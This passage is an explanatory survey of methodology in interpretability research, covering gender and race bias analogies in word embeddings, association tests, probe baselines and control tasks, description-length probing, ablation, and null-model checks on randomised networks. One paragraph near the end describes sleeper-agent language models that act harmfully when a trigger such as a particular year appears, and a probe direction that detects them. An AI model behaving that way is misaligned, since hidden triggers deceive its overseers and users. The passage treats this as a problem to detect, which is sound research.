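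The pair formula still leaves some choices to the researcher. Its threshold can't be tuned against correct answers, because no set of them exists. The search also covered only part of the vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases and dropped any with capitals, digits, punctuation or too many characters, which left 26,377. "Gynecologist" is number 51,839 by frequency and "computer programmer" is number 57,255, so the cutoff removed both. The analogy in the paper's title, which includes "computer programmer", therefore can't have come from the pair formula on the reduced vocabulary. Nissim and colleagues attribute it to the ordinary sum formula.

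They varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?":

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
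| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

The original settings give "midwife". "Nurse" appears in four of the 25 cells, all with small vocabularies, and "gynecologist" in eleven. Some cells use more sensible settings than others, so these counts are not probabilities. But someone who saw only one cell could conclude that the embedding was blatantly sexist or that it was fine, depending on the cell.

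The critics initially misdescribed the threshold. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that it removes words *too similar* to the question's word, and they used this to explain the pair "lovely" and "brilliant", since "magnificent" and several other near-synonyms of "lovely" ranked higher in a plain search. The threshold actually removes words that are too far away, so it should not remove a near-synonym. The more likely explanation is the cosine in the score, which is higher for pairs that differ in gender, regardless of how close the words are. The published version describes the threshold correctly.

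### Words from further down the list

A program that solves analogies ranks every word in its vocabulary as a possible answer, and the researcher decides how much of the ranking to report. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues (2019) extended earlier work on gender bias to race and religion, using embeddings trained on Reddit text. They illustrated the bias with analogies they said they had hand-picked from the top answers.

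The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper, "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police," came from a mistake. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to what?" but accidentally asked "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" Their program therefore searched near criminal − Caucasian + black instead of criminal − black + Caucasian, which reverses the offset, as in Linzen's ADD-OPPOSITE baseline. "Police" was thus an answer for *black*, but they reported it as an answer for *Caucasian*. Manzini and colleagues confirmed the error to Nissim and colleagues.

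Swapping two words in a script is an easy mistake to make, but it matters more that the results didn't reveal the mistake. The wrong query still produced a list from which the team could pick examples that fitted the hypothesis, so the data were unlikely to contradict it.

Manzini and colleagues corrected the query and published two further versions with different examples. Nissim and colleagues checked the new examples on the same five embeddings, which differed only in the random seed used in training. They allowed the question's words as answers and averaged each reported word's rank across the five embeddings. In the second version, the average ranks ranged from 1.6 to 9.2, and three of the six words were not the top answer even when the question's words were excluded. In the third version, "landowner" had an average rank of 3.0, but "suburban" averaged 60.6, "servicemen" 211.6 and "warzone"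 7,172.

These positions need some caution because the paper does not make clear which formula produced its examples. Nissim and colleagues used the sum because it came closest to reproducing them. A very large average could also come from one bad run out of five. Still, Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies in the third version with any of the three formulas, even when they looked through the top ten results.

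Researchers have as much freedom in choosing the question as in choosing the answer. In the Reddit embeddings, "engineer" ranks seventh for "black is to killer as Asian is to what?" When the analogy is reversed to "Asian is to engineer as black is to what?", "killer" ranks 39th, behind words such as "operator", "technician" and "welder". Swapping synonyms can also change the ranking. In the Google News embeddings, "homemaker" ranks second when the question uses "computer programmer", right behind "computer programmer" itself. It falls to 165th when the question uses "programmer", though a stereotype about women and programming should not depend so heavily on the word "computer".

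The correction reached fewer people than the examples did. Neither later list includes the analogy in the paper's title, but the paper's entry in the official proceedings still has that title and no correction notice. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in the field, showed analogies from the second version in the opening speech of its 2019 conference. The researchers do not seem to have quarreled publicly. Nissim and colleagues thank Manzini, and Chang and Kalai from the 2016 team, for exchanging ideas.

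### Evidence of bias without analogies

Embeddings can contain social bias even if a particular analogy does not show it or measure how much there is. Nissim and colleagues repeatedly say that embeddings contain bias, but they deny that analogies are an accurate way to detect it. They think the usual practice has "exacerbated some possibly non-existing biases and perhaps hidden others".

Some evidence for bias in the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues doesn't depend on an exclusion rule or a single chosen job. They measured how far each occupation lies along the direction from "he" to "she" and compared this with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation is. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. When they repeated the measurement in a GloVe embedding learned from web pages, the occupations fell in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

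Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate one group of words with another. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosines instead of reaction times. To test whether male names go with careers and female names with family, it first gives each name w a score:

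s(w) = average cosine of w with career words − average cosine of w with family words

The effect size is the average s of the male names minus the average s of the female names, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. It can't exceed about 2 when the groups are equal in size. For career and family it was 1.81, so the two groups' values of s hardly overlap. A permutation test then reshuffles the names between the groups to measure how often chance gives a gap at least as large.

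Researchers still choose the word lists, but Caliskan and colleagues took theirs from earlier psychological studies, so nobody had picked the words to suit the embedding. They also compared the embedding with employment data. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that an occupation's association with male or female words closely matched the share of men and women who work in it, so "bias" in this sense includes accurate reflections of an unequal world.

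An association test can also give a null result, whereas an analogy query under the exclusion rule cannot, because it always returns a word other than those in the query. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), for example, used a version of the test with larger word lists and found no clear difference in positive or negative sentiment between male and female names.

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generates the tests automatically to reduce the influence of the researcher's expectations. Crowd workers found the resulting associations largely consistent with human stereotypes about race, gender, religion and age. The method could also find biases that a researcher wouldn't think to look for, such as those against certain Indian surnames.

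### Analogies as a measure of how much

The alteration that turned "nurse" into "physician" offers a test of whether analogies measure the amount of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues called it debiasing, and it cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the best 150 from 19% to 6%. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the same altered embedding without analogies. They took the words that had leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she" before the change, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and tested whether the two groups could still be told apart.

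| Measure | Before debiasing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pairs among the best 150 | 19% | 6% |
| 1,000 words sorted into two clusters, match with original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 words, accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and the share of male-leaning words among its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

The bias had fallen by about two thirds when measured by the count of analogies, but most of it remained by the other measures. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The association tests for names also remained significant, although the one about arts and science was only barely so (p = 0.0467).

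Gonen and Goldberg's results also depend on their evaluation choices. They used the most strongly gendered words, so the 92.5% figure doesn't describe the whole vocabulary, and guessing would already score about 50%. The link between women and some of these words, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", is hardly a stereotype. A classifier might also succeed by recognising topics, such as sport, that are associated with one gender. These points make it harder to say how much bias is left, but they don't make the analogy count a good measure of it.

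Gonen and Goldberg call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and see the practical danger in other word associations. A program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer men from words that are associated with men but don't refer to them, even if "he" and "she" are equally far from every job title.

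## What a probe's accuracy should be compared with

Gonen and Goldberg's gender classifier was a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's vectors. Most probes work on activations. Researchers use them to look for tense, grammatical structure and many other properties inside language models, and the result is usually a percentage. A probe might tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech with 97% accuracy from one layer's activations. Whether that result supports the claim that the layer encodes parts of speech depends on what we compare it with, and common comparisons sometimes lead to different conclusions.

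### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run text through a network without changing it, save the activations for each word at one layer, and pair them with labels. They train the probe on most of the pairs and measure its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. A *linear probe* scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the label with the highest score. A *multilayer probe* has one or more hidden layers of its own between the activations and the scores, so it can learn more complicated patterns.

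The tiny network described at the start has activations (1, 3) for cat, (0, 4) for dog and (7, 0) for car. A linear probe that subtracts the first number from the second gets a positive result for the two animals and a negative one for the car, so its accuracy is 100%. But suppose we arbitrarily label cat and car "yes" and dog "no". A linear probe that checks whether the first number is above 0.5 also gets all three right. With so few words, a linear probe can fit any labels.

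Testing a probe on new sentences is a weaker check against memorisation than it seems, because most words in those sentences also occurred in the training sentences. A probe that has learned to map "dog" to its label will label the word correctly in nearly every sentence.

A probe can also score high because one label is much more common than the others. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict whether two expressions in a sentence refer to the same thing. A linear probe was 81.2% accurate, but always giving the more common answer would have been 78.3% accurate.

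A probe can sometimes get the right answer from other cues in the input. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained probes to find the tense of a sentence's main verb from a single vector for the whole sentence. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could do well without information about which verb was the main one. The labels also came from a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and one of the encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) had learned to reproduce that parser's output. Its vectors gave 95.1% accuracy on whether the subject was singular or plural, although a hand check of 200 sentences found that only 88% of the parser's labels were right, so the encoder had picked up the parser's mistakes.

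### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, their *control task* works like this:

1. For each distinct word in the text, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
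3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The network can't have learned these tags, because they were drawn at random after it was trained. The probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

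Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes a vector for each word in its context. These are the results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point, but it is more than 21 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to at most a few dozen units removed much of its capacity to memorise and hardly affected its accuracy on real tags. Hidden layers with hundreds of units were common at the time, and a reader who saw only the 97.3% accuracy would have had no reason to ask about their size. Dropout, which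 switches off random units during training, is the usual remedy for an over-flexible probe, but it did not help here. Selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

The results were worse for a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on in the grammar of the sentence. In the control version, each distinct word always attaches either to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A multilayer probe reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe scored 6.6 points higher on the real task than on the control, but its accuracy on the real task was only 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a simple probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

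Low selectivity means that the probe could have succeeded largely by memorising, but the experiment can't show whether it did. A control accuracy of 71.2% doesn't mean that 71.2 of the 97.2 points came from memorising. Selectivity also isn't the "real" part of the accuracy, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and recognising the word is then a legitimate way to find its tag.

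The control changed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. Several earlier studies had found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer than on the second. Hewitt and Liang compared both with an encoder of the same type that had random weights and worked on ELMo's word vectors:

| Vectors | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | Multilayer probe, accuracy | Multilayer probe, selectivity |
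|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with random weights | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer use the word's identity to guess its tag. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

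In the multilayer column, the second layer scores 97.0% and the random encoder 97.1%, but their difference in selectivity suggests that probes on the random encoder depend much more on recognising words. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this and might conclude that training had put nothing about parts of speech into the second layer.

### Encoders that were never trained

Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already found that an untrained network can do surprisingly well on grammatical tasks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, they compared several kinds of training to see which gives a network the most grammatical information. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and included one left at its random starting values. This untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech, and within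 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags.

They then trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences. The best of the trained networks lost 2 points on the first task and 9 on the second. The untrained network fell below every trained one, and even below a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words. A random LSTM mixes the words of a sentence together without discarding much, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the current word's vector. Probes on the untrained network did better at this than probes on any trained network. The size of the probe's training set therefore mattered a great deal, and in this case a large one made training the LSTM look less useful than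 it was.

Conneau and colleagues included untrained encoders in a set of ten tasks. Here are five of them, with accuracies in percent for one type of encoder:

| Task | Most common answer | Average of word embeddings | Untrained encoder | Trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether someone has swapped a word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
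| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Main parts of the sentence, in order | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

The translation encoder's accuracy looks impressive on every row when compared with always guessing the most common answer. But it scores no higher than an untrained copy of itself on tense or swapped words, about 10 points higher on sentence structure, and 30 points lower on word content. The claim that translation teaches an encoder about sentence structure still holds under this comparison, but a claim that it teaches tense would need other evidence.

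The swapped-word row is odd because averaged word embeddings barely beat guessing, yet an untrained network reaches 73%. This gap comes partly from how the encoder combines its word-by-word vectors into one. The encoders in the table take the largest value in each dimension. Encoders that keep only the final vectors score 51.1% untrained and 52.0% after training on the same translation task. The score therefore depends far more on how the encoder combines the vectors than on whether it was trained.

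"Untrained" can also mean different things. Conneau and colleagues put random weights on top of trained word embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang did. Li and colleagues reset every parameter in GPT-2, and a multilayer probe then correctly identified only 47.9% of parts of speech, against 94.0% in the trained model. Trained embeddings may explain some of the gap between that 47.9% and the 97.1% from Hewitt and Liang's random encoder. They can't explain all of it, since Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also started from random values throughout and did well. The type of network and how long the probe was trained probably matter too.

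### Objections to the control task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, since people learn words partly that way. They also think the random control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible solution.

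Their main argument is about what a probe measures. Let T be the correct tag and R the network's vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before we see the vector, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the vector carries about the tag is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But a probe q has an average prediction error in bits, H_q(T | R), which can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty. Therefore

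I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe has a smaller error, which raises the right-hand side and brings it closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. "The vectors encode the structure" and "the probe has learned the task" are then not competing explanations, because a probe can learn the task from the vectors only if they contain the information.

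The argument is sound if the question is how much information is present, but it also makes that question less interesting. A network computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, the vectors contain exactly as much. We would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about the network. They conclude that the field should study *ease of extraction*, and acknowledge that many researchers who prefer simple probes may already have had this in mind.

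They replace the control task with a *control function*, which removes the context from a vector and leaves only the word. They then measure how much information is lost. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits. A multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google, leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and fastText, a set of ordinary word embeddings, leaves 0.39. Context therefore adds 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4% of H(T). For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the gain in English is 12%, the highest of the eleven languages they tested.

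For parts of speech, the gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. A negative gain is impossible in theory, since the BERT vector determines the word, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to probes having too little data to approach the theoretical limit. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but their estimates of the amount of information still partly reflected how hard that information was to extract.

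The choice between control tasks and control functions may matter less in practice than it seems. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that Zhu and Rudzicz later showed the two to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

A different problem with selectivity is that control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from their vectors, as Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the ELMo layers implies. Selectivity treats control accuracy as a property of the probe alone, since the network can't have learned random tags. If that were right, the same probe should score about equally well on random tags with any vectors. But Li and colleagues' multilayer probe scored 69.6% on random tags with the trained GPT-2 and 45.7% with the randomly reset one, and their linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%.

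The choice of comparison can affect which method researchers choose. Li and colleagues tested an alternative to probes in which they trained a prefix of adjustable vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. On the randomly reset network, this method scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. Its selectivity on the trained network was only 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear one. It therefore ranks best of the three methods when the comparison is with the reset network, but worst when it is based on selectivity.

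### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

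One method, the *online code*, avoids sending the probe at all. With 45 tags, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits each. Both of them train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next batch of labels)

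Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the labels in the next batch. A probe learns a strong pattern in the vectors early, so the later batches take few bits to encode. If the probe has to memorise words one at a time instead, it keeps making mistakes that add many bits for much longer.

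Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a multilayer probe of the kind that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags (kilobits) | Description length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

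On the first layer, the accuracies for real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits, with about 0.1 bits for each real tag and more than 0.5 for each random one. In the top row, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because the word alone determines a random tag while a real one may depend on context. The real tags still have the shorter description, so they are easier to learn.

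A second method, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave the same pattern. Description length stayed stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy-based comparisons depend on the design. It is a reasonable measure of how easily information can be extracted, and it explains why using less training data or a smaller hidden layer worked for earlier researchers, since both limit the effort available to the probe. Belinkov notes, however, that the result still depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the network.

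### Two fair comparisons, two rankings

Each comparison removes a different explanation for a high score:

| Subtract the score of… | and what is left can't come from… |
|---|---|
| the most common label | an uneven mix of labels |
| each word's most common label | the word alone |
| averaged word embeddings | word meanings without word order |
| an untrained encoder | the input and the network's design |
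| a probe trained on random labels | a probe's ability to memorise words from the same vectors |

In an invented study, a team wants to know which of two layers is better at encoding parts of speech. It reports the following accuracies:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, real tags | 92% | 90% |
| Same layer before training, real tags | 85% | 78% |
| Trained network, random tags | 62% | 70% |
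| Lead over the untrained layer | 7 points | 12 points |
| Selectivity | 30 points | 20 points |

Training contributed more to layer B, while the probe's success on layer A is harder to attribute to memorised words. Both findings are correct, and both comparisons are legitimate. But readers who see only the claim that layer A "encodes grammar best" in the abstract can't know that the other comparison would have put layer B first.

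Subtracting the same baseline from two layers' accuracies, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, can't change which layer ranks higher. Hewitt and Liang used one random encoder as the baseline for both ELMo layers, and with a linear probe the first layer beats it by 0.9 points and the second by 0.3. The first layer also has the shorter, and therefore better, description length in Voita and Titov's results, at 96 kilobits compared with 115, so only selectivity ranks the second layer higher.

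Choosing a control requires considering what other information a probe could use to predict the label. Hewitt and Liang's control assigns labels by word, and Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the idea to position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a language model while it wrote out its reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations made the immediate answer correct, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict which ones would.

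In LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of the activations succeeded, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 83% of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They also kept all activations from one question together when splitting the data, so that no probe was tested on a chain of reasoning it had trained on.

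That left position. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might simply detect how far along the text was. The study used two controls. One gives every activation at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. These are the averages over 25 tasks:

| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Layer 29 | Layer 31 |
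|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.620 |
| AUROC, labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Selectivity, first control | 0.221 | 0.218 |
| Selectivity, second control | 0.284 | 0.286 |

Which layer is better depends on the control, but the differences are too small to matter. The main result holds up well, since position alone explains little of the 0.836. With the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers of the two models in the study. The weakest case was a set of questions about causes in Qwen 2.5 7B. The real probe's AUROC was 0.524 and the first control probe did slightly better, so the real probe is no evidence that the activations encode the difference.

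### Readable or used

A probe can pass all these comparisons and still find a property the network never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how this changed the model's word predictions. A standard probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how important that property was for the task.

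The removal has to work for such a test to mean anything. A common shortcut is to ablate only the direction that the probe found. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Ablating a probe's direction doesn't establish whether the network needed the property, although researchers often take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it did and no drop as evidence that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows this with a two-number example. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the network's accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though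 the network depends on y.

Jiang tested this on small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has had an odd number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Amnesic probing instead trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps until new probes do no better than chance. Since deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. On the first two tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, which would usually suggest that they didn't need the property. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98%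 of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated less than 4%.

On the bracket task, the comparison with random directions changed the interpretation. The procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, which in a transformer eliminated 93% of the accuracy above chance. But removing 100 random directions eliminated 59%, so much of the damage had nothing to do with brackets. With 32 directions, the procedure eliminated 83% and random removal only 4%, which is much better evidence that the damage was specific to brackets.

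These results are limited because many runs removed the maximum of 100 directions without reducing probes to chance accuracy. In one type of network, a new probe was still 86% accurate on the odd-or-even task, where guessing gives 50%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run, probes fell to chance but the network solved the task as well as before, so a probe can read a property that the network doesn't need for the task.

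Even "the best layer for the probe" can hide a choice. On the bracket task, the probe reached exactly 100% accuracy at several layers, so the tie-breaking rule decided which one counted as best. For one type of network, the selected layer switched between two layers from run to run. Ablating the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance at one layer and none at the other. Averaging over runs would have made this difference between layers look like random variation between networks.

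For some purposes it is enough that a property can be read from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. The detector was a single direction, calculated by taking the average activation after a "yes" answer to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracting the average after a "no" answer. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

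MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that triggered and normal activations are so far apart that many directions would separate them. A score of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the detector can flag triggered activations in these models, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents the model's awareness of danger unless unrelated directions score clearly lower.

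## Comparing with networks and features that learned nothing

One way to check a method is to run it on something that can't have the property it is meant to detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how neuroscientists did this with brain imaging in 2009. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations.

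The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 unrelated quantities at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant by chance. A *multiple-comparison correction* requires stronger evidence from each test. The simplest version divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 would need a p-value below 0.00005.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a similar check on neural networks. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels in a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers and found that the maps could still look plausible. A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognise anything, so a plausible-looking map is poor evidence of what a trained network has learned.

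### Null models, baselines and significance tests

The salmon and the randomised network are both *null models*. A null model is a system that lacks what researchers are looking for, and they analyse it in the same way as the real system. It differs from a baseline, which only needs to be simpler, and from a significance test, which measures how easily chance could produce a result.

Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of 10,000 film reviews from a network's activations with 80% accuracy. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing would get about 50%, and a significance test against guessing gives a p-value of practically zero. A baseline that counts cheerful and gloomy words gets 75%, and a new probe trained on the same network with random weights gets 79%. Training the network therefore added only one point, even though luck can't explain the 80%.

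The same system can serve as both a null model and a baseline. In probing studies, for example, researchers compared trained encoders with untrained ones, which served as both.

Researchers also have to choose what the null model removes. They can randomise every weight, randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or take a copy of the network from partway through training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything after them measures what training added in the later layers, while randomising the embeddings too measures what training added overall. The choice matters because a result can exceed one null model and only match another.

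### The salmon experiment on BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two analyses of a BERT model with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer, and marked every correlation whose p-value was below 0.05. They deliberately omitted the correction for multiple comparisons to imitate the salmon study, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after correction.

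They also trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this result, because the probe's success isn't luck. As in the earlier probing studies, random layers can preserve enough of the input for a probe to use, so the result doesn't show that the network had learned to work out sentiment.

For cases like this the paper proposes a test against many randomised networks. Let T be the score of the method on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy. Researchers randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis on each copy, and calculate

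p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 copies it is about 0.0099. The researchers applied this test with 100 copies to three probing tasks:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
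- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used a small language model, Pythia-160M, and kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone let a probe predict about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers this fell to about 38%. By the final layers the trained model was clearly better than the random copies.

The sentiment result shows that scoring well above chance was not evidence of learning in this experiment. It doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences to work with and the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers. The paper similarly notes that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings.

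The result for places shows that much of the map of the world a probe finds in the last layer was already in the embeddings. Those embeddings come from training too, so the map is still learned, but most of it doesn't come from the layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia models, an open family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of each model in five versions:

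- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, but with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as in the trained model;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before its first step of training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a word's embedding every time the word occurred.

The last version is a control that should fail, because words no longer have their own vectors. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active.

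In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy followed a broadly similar pattern. The score therefore depended much more on whether a word always had the same vector than on whether the network had learned anything.

Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for the randomised versions of their smaller models, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. A clear gap in a small model is therefore not evidence enough that a large model would show one too.

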